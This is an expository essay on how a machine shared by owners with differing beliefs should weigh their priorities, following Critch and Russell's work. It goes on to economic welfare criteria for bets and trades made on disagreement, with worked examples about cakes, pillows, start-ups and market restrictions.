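If they start with equal priority and the cake looks red, Alice's priority becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while sharing it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red, and gives it to Bob if it looks green. In advance, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from equal sharing. (Whichever tint appears, their utilities add up to 30, when sharing would have produced 40.)

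Neither owner cares about the tint, and a robot that served only one of them would ignore it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to a bet on the year Michael Jackson was born. Whoever pays out the stakes needs to know the year, even if it doesn't matter to any decision the two bettors face.

A robot that kept its weights fixed could not reproduce the bet:

| Fixed weight on Alice | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
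|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | shares it or gives it to Bob | 0 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | shares it | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | shares it or gives it to Alice | 20 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Above 2/3 | gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

In every row, at least one owner expects 20 or less. At the two exact values where its options tie, the robot can choose based on the tint, but it still can't give both owners an expected 27.

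A small disagreement doesn't lead to a bet. If Alice thought the chance of red was 0.6 and Bob thought it was 0.4, a bet would be worth only 18 to each of them, and the robot would share the cake whatever its tint.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built and tested a simple agent of this kind on a small grid representing a frozen lake. The first owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and was certain every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and thought it had a 20 per cent chance of slipping to a neighbouring square on each move.

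In the first test, moves always succeeded. The machine initially headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned towards goal 1. Each success multiplied the first owner's relative priority by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight successes raised it about sixfold. In the second test, moves could slip, and the first one did. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's priority fell permanently to zero, and the machine went to goal 2.

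Desai and colleagues also asked when an owner would notice they were losing. At each point on the machine's path, they simulated 100 continuations under the losing owner's model and averaged the rewards. In the first test, the second owner's expectations stayed high until the machine turned, because this owner kept expecting a slip that would have wiped out the first owner's priority. After the turn, they fell sharply. In the second test, the first owner lost all hope after one move.

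The experiment illustrates the theorem more than tests it. The machine had both models from the start and only had to work out which predicted better. For this reason, a reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, objected to calling it reinforcement learning. The owners were also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept such a machine.

In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said that a few individuals were interested in the result but no research group had taken it up. More recent papers address related problems. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research on how AI systems should combine people's differing preferences, the part of Critch's problem that remains when everyone has the same beliefs. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), an employer and an agent have different models of how the environment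 changes, and the employer has to infer the agent's model to design a good contract. That agent has its own interests and only one employer, so the question of whose priority should rise doesn't come up.

Critch and Russell hoped that better ways of sharing control would lead people to replace separate machines with shared ones, such as one office assistant for a whole team. *Worse Together* (2026) gives some evidence in favor of sharing. In four test environments, giving each user a separate AI agent often produced worse results than using one coordinator for everybody, partly because agents left work unfinished or failed to pass on requests. The size of the difference varied between models and environments, and separate agents sometimes did better. The study did not test Critch's rule for setting priorities.

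### Should accurate forecasts earn influence?

Under Critch's rule, the owner who forecasts better gains influence over what the machine tries to achieve, even if both owners are wrong. That is hard to defend as fair, since people who predict the weather well don't deserve to have their interests count for more.

In the interview with Filan, Critch describes the theorem as a statement about what Pareto optimality requires, not a recommendation, and says that following it could have many bad outcomes. Critch doesn't defend the rule as fair. The rule is valuable because it gets people to cooperate at all. Each side compares the joint plan with the best it could do if the talks failed. If Alice and Bob could each get 25 elsewhere, they would both turn down equal sharing, which is worth 20, but accept the bet, which each values at 27.

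The drawback is that some people will sign only because they are mistaken. In Critch's example, a guest agrees to record a podcast with a particular service, trusting it to protect their privacy, while the host knows that it won't. The guest loses that bet once, whereas a shared machine could settle bets against the same owner at every step. Critch sees a trade-off between fairness and cooperation here and has no formula for balancing them. A NIPS reviewer raised a related doubt, that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. Such owners might refuse the bet even if each expected to gain from it.

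Filan replied that stock markets also reward people who know more, and that most people seem to put up with them. Someone who knows little about companies can buy an index fund and do reasonably well. Critch answered that not everyone puts up with them, and cited the Occupy Wall Street protests.

Owners of a shared machine have some protection of this kind if they doubt their own models. If Ben gave Ana's model a probability of just one tenth, her priority relative to his could never grow more than tenfold, just as Zoe's prior limited her losses to Xenia. But an owner who is certain of a wrong model, as Ben is, has no such protection.

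### Keeping the losing owner in

After 100 rounds with 60 As, Ana's priority is 348 times Ben's. Ben still believes his model and thinks he has been unlucky. By that model, about 30 more typical rounds would make their priorities equal again, so he may be willing to wait. But he would prefer a new contract that restored equal priority immediately, and if he can switch the machine off, he can threaten to do so to demand one.

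Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the owners still uphold the contract after the machine settles their bets. If the loser can insist on half the cake after seeing the tint, the bet is worth only 20 to each owner, no more than sharing would be. Their model also gives the owners no control over the machine once it is running, although real owners usually keep some.

### What the owners must know about each other

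The theorem assumes that the owners have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they choose the policy, and that neither wants to revise their beliefs further. By Aumann's theorem, owners who update by Bayes' rule can meet both conditions only if they have different priors. If Bob's confidence in green might instead come from having seen the cake, it is evidence that Alice should use. Writing the bet into the policy would then just transfer cake from the owner who knew less to the one who knew more.

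Critch proposes that owners could trade information for influence, so Alice might accept a lower starting weight in return for what Bob knows. How they should set the terms is an open question. In the interview, Critch doubts that people ever have full common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people may argue about whether a loss of privacy would cause distress without finding out that they mean different things by the word. In Critch's experience, talking for longer always turns up some misunderstanding or difference in information behind a lasting dispute.

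Critch lists other ways the theory differs from real owners and machines. People can't write out their complete models and utilities, so a machine would have to learn them. The theory also treats the machine as separate from its environment, which poorly describes software that others could copy or simulate. And people change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new, which a Bayesian owner never does.

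### Reasons to misstate a belief

The cake example shows that the rule doesn't always discourage cheating. One NIPS reviewer thought it would, because an owner gains priority by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose the starting priorities are equal, and each owner can either report their true probability or claim to think the two tints equally likely.

| Who claims even chances | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
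|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Alice gets the cake | Bob gets the cake | 27 | 27 |
| Alice | Alice gets the cake | they share it | 29 | 18 |
| Bob | they share it | Bob gets the cake | 18 | 29 |
| Both | they share it | they share it | 20 | 20 |

If Alice is honest, her priority after a red tint is nine times Bob's, but anything more than twice his would get her the whole cake. By claiming even chances, she gives up priority she doesn't need after red and gains enough after green to keep half the cake. Whatever Bob does, she expects more from the false report than from the true one, and the same is true for him. If both report falsely, they lose the whole benefit of the bet.

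Brown and Rogers (2008), in *Diverse Beliefs*, find a similar problem among traders. Their traders disagree about the average value of a risky asset and submit orders based on whatever beliefs they choose to profess. The price is a weighted average of the professed beliefs, with more weight on traders who are less averse to risk or more certain about the asset. When all of them respond to each other in this way, each trader does best to profess

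(1 − p) × true belief + p × price

where p is the trader's weight in the price.

Suppose Ana expects the asset to be worth 70 and Ben expects 40, and they are equally certain and equally risk-averse. If both report their beliefs honestly, the price is 55. If only Ana misstates her belief, she does best to report 60. That lowers the price to 50, raises the value of the trade to her by a third and cuts its value to Ben by more than half. If both misstate their beliefs, Ana reports 62.5 and Ben reports 47.5. The price returns to 55, but they trade half as much as if both had been honest, and each gains a quarter less.

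Brown and Rogers prove that when all traders misreport, they never all benefit and can all end up worse off. Their formula also suggests that the problem is worse for a shared machine than for a large market. One trader among thousands has a tiny p and hardly any reason to misreport, but two equal owners each have a p of one half, and so more reason to misreport.

### Agreeing on the contract

The theorem doesn't determine the starting priorities. Always giving Alice the whole cake is Pareto optimal too, but Bob would never agree to it. Owners may also find the weights a crude bargaining tool. As long as Alice's starting priority is between 2/9 and 9/2 times Bob's, the robot carries out the same bet. At 9/2, it is indifferent between that bet, worth 27 to each, and a policy of sharing the cake if it looks green, worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob. If the owners had agreed on a compromise between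 the two, the weights alone would not make the robot follow it. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities slightly to remove such ties.

Owners who disagree about the environment may also disagree about how well they would do by holding out for better terms. Many economists have blamed strikes and lawsuits on optimism about holding out. *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) shows that this explanation depends on how long the optimism lasts.

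Suppose two people can divide a dollar today or tomorrow, and it loses 30 per cent of its value if they wait. One of them makes an offer each day, and each is certain of being the one who makes it tomorrow. Whoever makes tomorrow's offer can take everything, because the other gets nothing by refusing. Each therefore expects a whole dollar tomorrow, which is worth $0.70 today. No division today can give both of them $0.70, so they wait.

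Now suppose there are four days, and each person is always certain of making all the remaining offers. They won't agree on day 3, for the reason just given. On day 2, each thinks waiting will bring the whole dollar two days later, which is worth 0.49 on day 2. Whoever makes the offer on day 2 can therefore offer the other 0.49 and keep 0.51. On day 1, each expects to get that 0.51 the next day, which is worth only 0.36 on day 1. Together they need less than a dollar to accept, so they agree at once. Each is still certain of making the day 2 offer, but would gain little from making it, because the other is optimistic about later days and would have to be offered 0.49.

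For the general result, let S be the sum of the shares that the two people expect at the start of a given day, and let S′ be the same sum for the next day. A dollar tomorrow is worth δ today, and y is the sum of their probabilities of making today's offer, minus one. If they can agree today, then

S = 1 + y × (1 − δS′)

They can agree today if δS′ is at most 1, and they could have agreed yesterday if δS is at most 1. Optimism means that y is between 0 and 1, so if S′ is between 1 and 1/δ, the formula puts S between 1 and 2 − δ, which is never more than 1/δ. Therefore, if agreement is possible on one such day, it is possible on every earlier day. Delay can happen only near the end, so people who will remain optimistic for long enough agree immediately.

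The theorem assumes that making an offer today doesn't change anyone's beliefs about who will make later offers. It also assumes that those beliefs are common knowledge, since otherwise bargainers might hold out to gain a reputation for optimism. In a later paper, Yildiz describes another reason for delay. If the bargainers can learn, each may wait because they expect events to soon prove them right and persuade the other.

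Persistent optimism doesn't help either if it is about what people could get without an agreement. Suppose two countries are each sure that building an AI system alone tomorrow would bring them 75 per cent of the total benefit. With the same loss from delay, each would demand at least 52.5 per cent today, and together their demands would exceed the total. This resembles the race that Critch hoped a jointly owned machine would prevent.

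Bets might close such a gap. Yildiz shows that when people bargain over risky assets, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium if they can reach every Pareto-optimal allocation throughout the bargaining. A machine that settles bets makes more of these allocations available to its owners, but it can settle only bets about things it observes. If the countries disagree about who would win a race and then sign an agreement, no race takes place, so the machine can't settle a bet on who would have won.

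## Whether trade on disagreement makes the group better off

The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson once argued about the filling of a pillow. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) tell the story with numbers in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. Stiglitz puts the probability that the filling is natural down at 0.9 and Wilson puts it at 0.1, so they bet $100. They can settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner has to pay $50 for a new one. Each man expects to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 dollars.

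The bet is a Pareto improvement by the two men's own beliefs, but whatever is in the pillow, one pays the other $100 and together they end up $50 poorer.

Economists usually approve of any trade that both sides want and that harms nobody else. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue that this approval should depend on why people trade. Suppose two people swap an apple for a banana because each prefers the other's fruit, and two others bet on next year's oil price because they disagree about it. The same equations describe both trades. But an observer has no reason to talk anyone out of the fruit swap, because tastes can't be wrong, whereas at least one of the bettors has misjudged the odds.

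### Judging a trade by shared beliefs

Brunnermeier and colleagues propose a belief-neutral test, which evaluates outcomes for everyone using the same probabilities and repeats this for every mixture of the group's beliefs. For Ana and Ben, the mixtures are all the chances of A from 0.4 to 0.7. One version of the test adds up the members' expected utilities with fixed weights. An outcome is belief-neutral superior to another if its total is at least as high under every mixture and higher under at least one. With equal weights and dollars as utility, not betting on the pillow is superior to betting because the bet loses the group $50 under every mixture.

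The other version uses no weights. An outcome is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every mixture of the agents' beliefs, some feasible alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ from one mixture to the next. By Stiglitz's belief, the bet moves an average of $80 from Wilson to him and destroys a pillow, so both would do better if Wilson gave him the $80 without betting. By Wilson's belief, both would do better if Stiglitz paid Wilson the $80 instead. An outcome is belief-neutral efficient if no such alternative exists under any mixture. Many outcomes are neither.

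Gilboa and colleagues propose a test called no-betting Pareto dominance. To pass, a trade must meet the usual requirement that everyone affected prefers it by their own beliefs. There must also be at least one probability distribution such that they would all prefer the trade if they all held that belief, though nobody has to actually hold it.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, called unanimity. A trade passes only if everyone involved gains according to everyone's beliefs. They imagine a father whose daughter asks him about a trade. He tells her that if her beliefs are right, her partner is making a mistake, and she should have warned her partner against trading.

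Two of their start-up examples show how these tests differ. In the first, Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds. She thinks the probability of success is 0.9, while Barry, an investor who is indifferent to risk, thinks it is only 0.3. He still puts up the money in return for half the profit. He gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so he expects to gain at any probability of success above 0.18. Agnes risks nothing, so both would still want the deal if they agreed on any such probability.

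Suppose Ada makes the same deal with Babbage, except that she must also work 16 hours a day for three years, and she would need $2.5 million to make up for that. The deal is then worthwhile for her only if the probability of success is above 0.56. She believes it is 0.9, but Babbage believes it is 0.3. He is happy to invest, even though his own estimate implies that the deal is bad for Ada.

Brunnermeier and colleagues also change the pillow story so that Wilson is 90 per cent sure the pillow contains poison. If he is right, nobody replaces the pillow, and getting rid of it brings him another $100.

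| | Would some shared belief make everyone want it? | Does everyone gain by each person's belief? | Total value under the mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bet | no | no | always lower |
| Pillow bet with possible poison | no | no | lower under some, higher under others |
| Agnes and Barry | yes | yes | always higher |
| Ada and Babbage | yes | no | lower under some, higher under others |

Failing the no-betting test only removes a reason to approve of a trade. The test can't rank the pillow bet below no bet, because both men want to bet. The belief-neutral test can rank it lower, because it doesn't count what each man expects to gain under his own beliefs. When the belief-neutral test is inconclusive, Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend leaving the market alone.

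The no-betting test also accepts beliefs outside the range of the group's own. In an example from the 2013 draft of *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Abigail and Bart have 2 units each and consider a joint project. It would leave Abigail with 3 and Bart with 0 in one state, Abigail with 0 and Bart with 3 in a second, and both with 4 in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. The project passes the test because a shared belief in the third state would justify it, although both consider that state impossible. Gilboa and colleagues reply that Abigail, Bart or both must be wrong about the first two states, so both may be wrong about the third. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the test easy to pass, since a project can qualify if someone can describe a far-fetched state in which it makes everyone much better off.

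Pure bets, in which people start with safe wealth and only redistribute it, don't have this loophole. Nobody in the model likes risk, so if some shared belief made everyone prefer the bet, each person would have to expect more money than before. But the bet doesn't increase the total amount of money, so people who share a belief can't all expect more.

### Ana and Ben's first trade

When Ana and Ben traded claims at 0.55, they didn't reduce their combined wealth, but each gave up a safe 100 units for a risky holding. The table shows the change in their expected log wealth, their measure of utility.

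| Chance of A | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Ana's belief) | +0.047 | −0.137 | −0.09 |
| 0.4 (Ben's belief) | −0.147 | +0.045 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 (the true chance) | −0.017 | −0.076 | −0.09 |

Ana gains 0.047 by her own belief, and Ben gains 0.045 by his. Both lose by the true odds. The trade is as bad for Ana as a certain loss of 1.7 units, and as bad for Ben as a certain loss of 7.3. Ana's average wealth rises, but the extra risk outweighs that gain.

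The trade benefits Ana only if the chance of A is above 0.627, and Ben only if it is below 0.475. No single belief satisfies both conditions, so the trade fails the no-betting test and therefore the stricter unanimity test. It also fails the belief-neutral test with equal weights, because total log wealth falls by about 0.08 in state A and 0.12 in state B.

The version without weights gives the same answer. For any chance of A from 0.4 to 0.7, replacing each person's risky holding with a safe amount that is equally good at those odds leaves between 8 and 9 of the 200 units to share.

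*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proves a general result of this kind. If two people with different beliefs both consume something, and the allocation is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs, then it isn't Pareto optimal under any single distribution, true or false. Under a single distribution, an optimal allocation would keep the ratio of Ana's marginal utility to Ben's the same in both states, and with logarithmic utility the ratio of their wealth would also be the same. But after the trade, Ana has 1.75 times Ben's wealth in state A and half of Ben's wealth in state B.

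Cancelling the trade would not necessarily make everyone better off. If the true chance of A were 0.65, cancelling it would hurt Ana. To be sure of helping both traders, a planner has to know that the chance lies between 0.475 and 0.627. Without that knowledge, the planner can tell that the trade is wasteful but not who should receive what cancelling it would save.

### The cake again

In Alice and Bob's bet on the cake, whoever backed the right tint got the whole cake, for a total utility of 30, whereas sharing it would have given 40. Alice would prefer the bet to sharing only if the probability of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3, so no single belief makes both prefer the bet. The bet is also belief-neutral inefficient. Under Alice's belief, for example, it gives her an expected utility of 27 and Bob 3. The robot could instead ignore the tint, give her the whole cake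 with probability 0.8 and otherwise share it, which would give her 28 and Bob 4.

As Critch pointed out, Alice and Bob could still accept the bet if each could get 25 elsewhere. If those alternatives are real, the pair does better by refusing, because they get 50 in total. But each might expect 25 only because they disagree. Suppose that without a deal they would race for the cake, damaging it slightly, so that the winner would get 28 and the loser nothing. If each is 90 per cent sure of winning, each expects about 25, yet the total is 28 whoever wins, which is less than the 30 from the bet. Compared with the race, the bet passes all three tests, although it fails them all when the alternative is sharing. So anyone applying the tests has to ask what people will do if they can't bet.

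### Respecting people's own beliefs

The obvious objection to the tests is that they overrule people about their own affairs. On one reading of Savage's theory, an agent's probabilities are part of that agent's preferences. The 2012 draft of *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* allows that Stiglitz and Wilson may have been expressing a preference for betting in those circumstances. They may also have enjoyed the bet enough to justify the price of a pillow. A planner could ask them whether either is true.

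Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore apply their test only when the planner knows that some people's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. They suggest identifying distorted beliefs by ruling out other explanations for people's choices. For example, many people invest heavily in their own employer or in companies in the same line of work, and tend to lose money on those investments. These investors can't be insuring themselves, since they would then buy shares that hold their value when their jobs are at risk. They can't have useful inside knowledge either, since they would then make money. The most plausible remaining explanation is that their beliefs are mistaken.

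This condition rules out Ana and Ben's case. They have different priors but have made no error in updating, and the 2014 article explicitly sets such cases aside. Gilboa and colleagues' argument covers more cases because their agents satisfy all of Savage's axioms. They object to a trade whose justification requires incompatible beliefs, however rational the traders are. To apply this objection to Ana and Ben, we need only accept that Ana's 0.7 and Ben's 0.4 are estimates of something and can't both be right.

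The belief-neutral test can go against people's wishes, most clearly when they don't trade. Suppose 1,000 drivers know that ten of them will have an accident, but each is sure it will be someone else. An accident without a seat belt costs 50,000, and wearing one is a nuisance worth 100. Nobody wears a belt, so the ten accidents cost 500,000. A law that made everyone wear one would cost 100,000 in nuisance. Each driver expects only to lose from the law, but it is better under every mixture of their beliefs, because every mixture includes ten accidents. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could support rules that make banks hold more capital.

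Yet their test does not apply to one person who puts all their savings into a single company's shares, because there is no conflicting belief to compare. Ben's mistake would hurt him just as much if he made it alone, so the distinction makes little sense if the aim is to protect him. But it does limit the planner to cases in which the disagreement itself proves that someone is wrong.

### Hedging and new assets

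Most financial trades are not pure bets. Suppose Ana starts with 50 units in state A and 150 in state B, and Ben starts with 150 and 50. They now have a good reason to trade even if they agree on the probabilities. With their usual beliefs of 0.7 and 0.4 that A will occur, an A claim costs about 0.54. Ana ends up with 123 units in A and 63 in B, and Ben with 77 and 137.

They have traded past the safe allocation of 100 each, but they still bear less risk than when they started. Total log wealth rises by 0.23 in state A and 0.14 in state B, so the belief-neutral test with equal weights favours the trade over no trade. The trade also passes the no-betting test, since both would gain if they shared a belief of 0.55. But each loses by the other's belief, so it fails the unanimity test. That test seems too strict, because at the true odds both are better off with the trade than without it.

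Stopping at 100 each would have been better still, with a gain of 0.29 in either state. Disagreement removed part of the benefit of insurance, and would remove all of it if the disagreement were larger or the risks to insure were smaller. The usual argument for introducing new financial assets, that only a complete market guarantees a Pareto-optimal outcome, is much weaker if some of the new trades are bets.

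Simsek studied this trade-off in a 2013 article on new financial assets. As Brunnermeier and colleagues describe the mechanism, an asset that helps people hedge their other risks also frees them to speculate more. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about a drug trial and bet on it by trading the company's shares, with Ana buying and Ben selling. The share price also depends on the general market, which they agree about, and the two sources of risk are equally large. If each person's position is proportional to the expected gain divided by the variance, the market risk halves their bets. Now someone introduces a fund that tracks the market. Ana sells it and Ben buys it, which removes the market risk from their positions, so they double their bets on the trial. The variance of their wealth also doubles, even though they agree about the new asset.

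### What speculation adds to information

Speculators may do some good if the hope of profit leads them to gather information. Brunnermeier and colleagues examine this in a model with two traders who have logarithmic utility. Half the time, each trader has an income of 10 in both states. The rest of the time, one has 5 in the first state and 15 in the second, and the other has the reverse. One trader can pay to learn which of these two situations they are in, and her trading then reveals it to the other.

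If both give each state a probability of one half, the information is useful only for insurance, and each benefits equally from it. The buyer pays the whole cost, so she may refuse to buy something that would be worth its price to the pair. Disagreement gives her another motive, because once she knows what to insure she can place larger bets. In their example, the information has these values in log wealth:

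| Probabilities of the first state | Value to the buyer, by her own belief | Combined value to both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.065 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.038 | 0.051 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.013 |

If the information costs 0.035, traders who agree won't buy it, although it would be worth nearly twice that to the pair. If their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the buyer pays for it, and the pair gain from her decision. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, she would also pay 0.04, which is three times what the information is worth to the pair.

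This benefit is small in this example compared with the loss from betting. Even if the information were free, traders with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would have a total log wealth of 4.43, compared with 4.54 for two traders who agreed and never learned anything. The balance could be different in a market whose prices guide other people's decisions, such as which factories to build, because one trader's research can then help thousands of people who never trade.

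Disagreement can also make those decisions worse. Where short selling is restricted, the resale premium by itself only moves money from buyers to sellers, but it can also lead a company to build too much. Suppose a company can build n units of capacity, each returning 2 − n on average. The best choice is one unit, for a total return of 1. If the chance to resell adds 0.2 to the price of each share, and the company issues one share per unit, it can raise its market value by building 1.1 units. The total return then falls to 0.99. The loss is the same under every mixture of the investors' beliefs, since they agree on the average return and disagree only about later news. Brunnermeier and colleagues show that a resale premium can also help, by reviving a market that buyers would otherwise avoid for fear that sellers know more than they do.

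### When fewer markets are better

A single bad bet does limited harm, but people who can trade for years may lose almost everything. Blume and colleagues simulate two people whose incomes add up to 1 in each period. One receives 2/3 and the other 1/3, and one of two equally likely states determines who gets the larger share. People with correct beliefs would insure each other fully and consume 0.5 each in every period.

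In one simulation, one person has correct beliefs while the other assigns a probability of 0.55 to the state in which her income is low. In a complete market she buys too much insurance against that state. Over 100 periods her average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432, and she runs up debts of about three years' income. She thinks she has been unlucky and expects to own everything in the end. Under the true probabilities, her loss is equivalent to a permanent cut in consumption of about 6 per cent.

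Blume and colleagues then compare ways of restricting the market. They assume the planner knows neither the true probability nor what people believe, so they judge each market by its worst case, the lowest welfare either person could end up with across all pairs of beliefs from 0.45 to 0.55. The table gives each result as the constant consumption that would be just as good, so the ideal is 0.5 when the true chance is one half.

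| Market | True chance 0.5 | True chance 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.468 | 0.393 |
| Complete, with debts limited to two years' income | 0.480 | 0.471 |
| Complete, with a tax on transactions | 0.481 | 0.448 |
| Safe bonds only | 0.497 | 0.480 |

The simplest market, which has only a safe bond, does best. People can save in good years and borrow in bad ones, but they can't bet on the next state. In the worst case with a true chance of 0.45, abolishing the market for state claims is worth as much as a permanent 22 per cent rise in consumption. A debt limit stops anyone from losing everything and gives them a chance to recover. A tax only slows the losses and makes it harder to rebuild wealth.

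The best debt limit in this economy is 36 per cent of a year's income. People who agreed would borrow 33 per cent to insure each other, so a well-chosen limit could leave room for almost all useful trade. When Blume and colleagues tighten the limit from sixteen years' income to two, the pessimist's consumption becomes less than half as volatile, but bond prices become four times as volatile. A regulator who judged the tighter limit by price stability would wrongly conclude that it had made people worse off.

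These figures are the strongest case for restrictions, because they come from a search for the beliefs with which complete markets do most harm. If everyone's beliefs lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the complete market is better than bonds alone. Even across the wider range, when the true chance is one half, allowing only bonds makes one person better off and the other worse off for more than half of all pairs of beliefs. Blume and colleagues consider the lack of incentive effects their most important limitation. Total income in their economy is fixed, so a limit on borrowing can't prevent anyone from starting a business. In a real economy it might stop Agnes as well as Ana. The journal version (2018) presents the work as an exploration of "potential social benefits" from restricting trade.

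### Telling bets from other trades

Darrell Duffie discussed policy towards this kind of trading in a 2014 article. According to Blume and colleagues, he questions how to measure welfare when beliefs differ, and weighs the benefits of less speculation against the hedging, liquidity and use of information that a policy might reduce.

The two versions of Ana and Ben's trade show how hard it is to avoid that sacrifice. In both, Ana buys A claims and sells B claims to Ben. She is betting if she starts with 100 units in each state, but mostly insuring herself if she starts with 50 and 150. A regulator who sees only the trade can't tell which she is doing without knowing about everything else that affects her wealth, including her job and her house.

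Large institutions are easier to check. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a pension fund and an investment bank that want approval for a complicated swap. They would list the possible states, show what each side holds before and after the swap, and produce one belief under which neither loses. The regulator would set the attitude to risk that each institution must use. It wouldn't need to know what either side believes, so they would have one less reason to lie about it. The institutions could still choose a convenient list of states, as Abigail and Bart's example shows, so someone would have to check that too. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for such rules is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money. If two pension funds bet against each other, one group of employees may lose its savings over a disagreement it had no part in.
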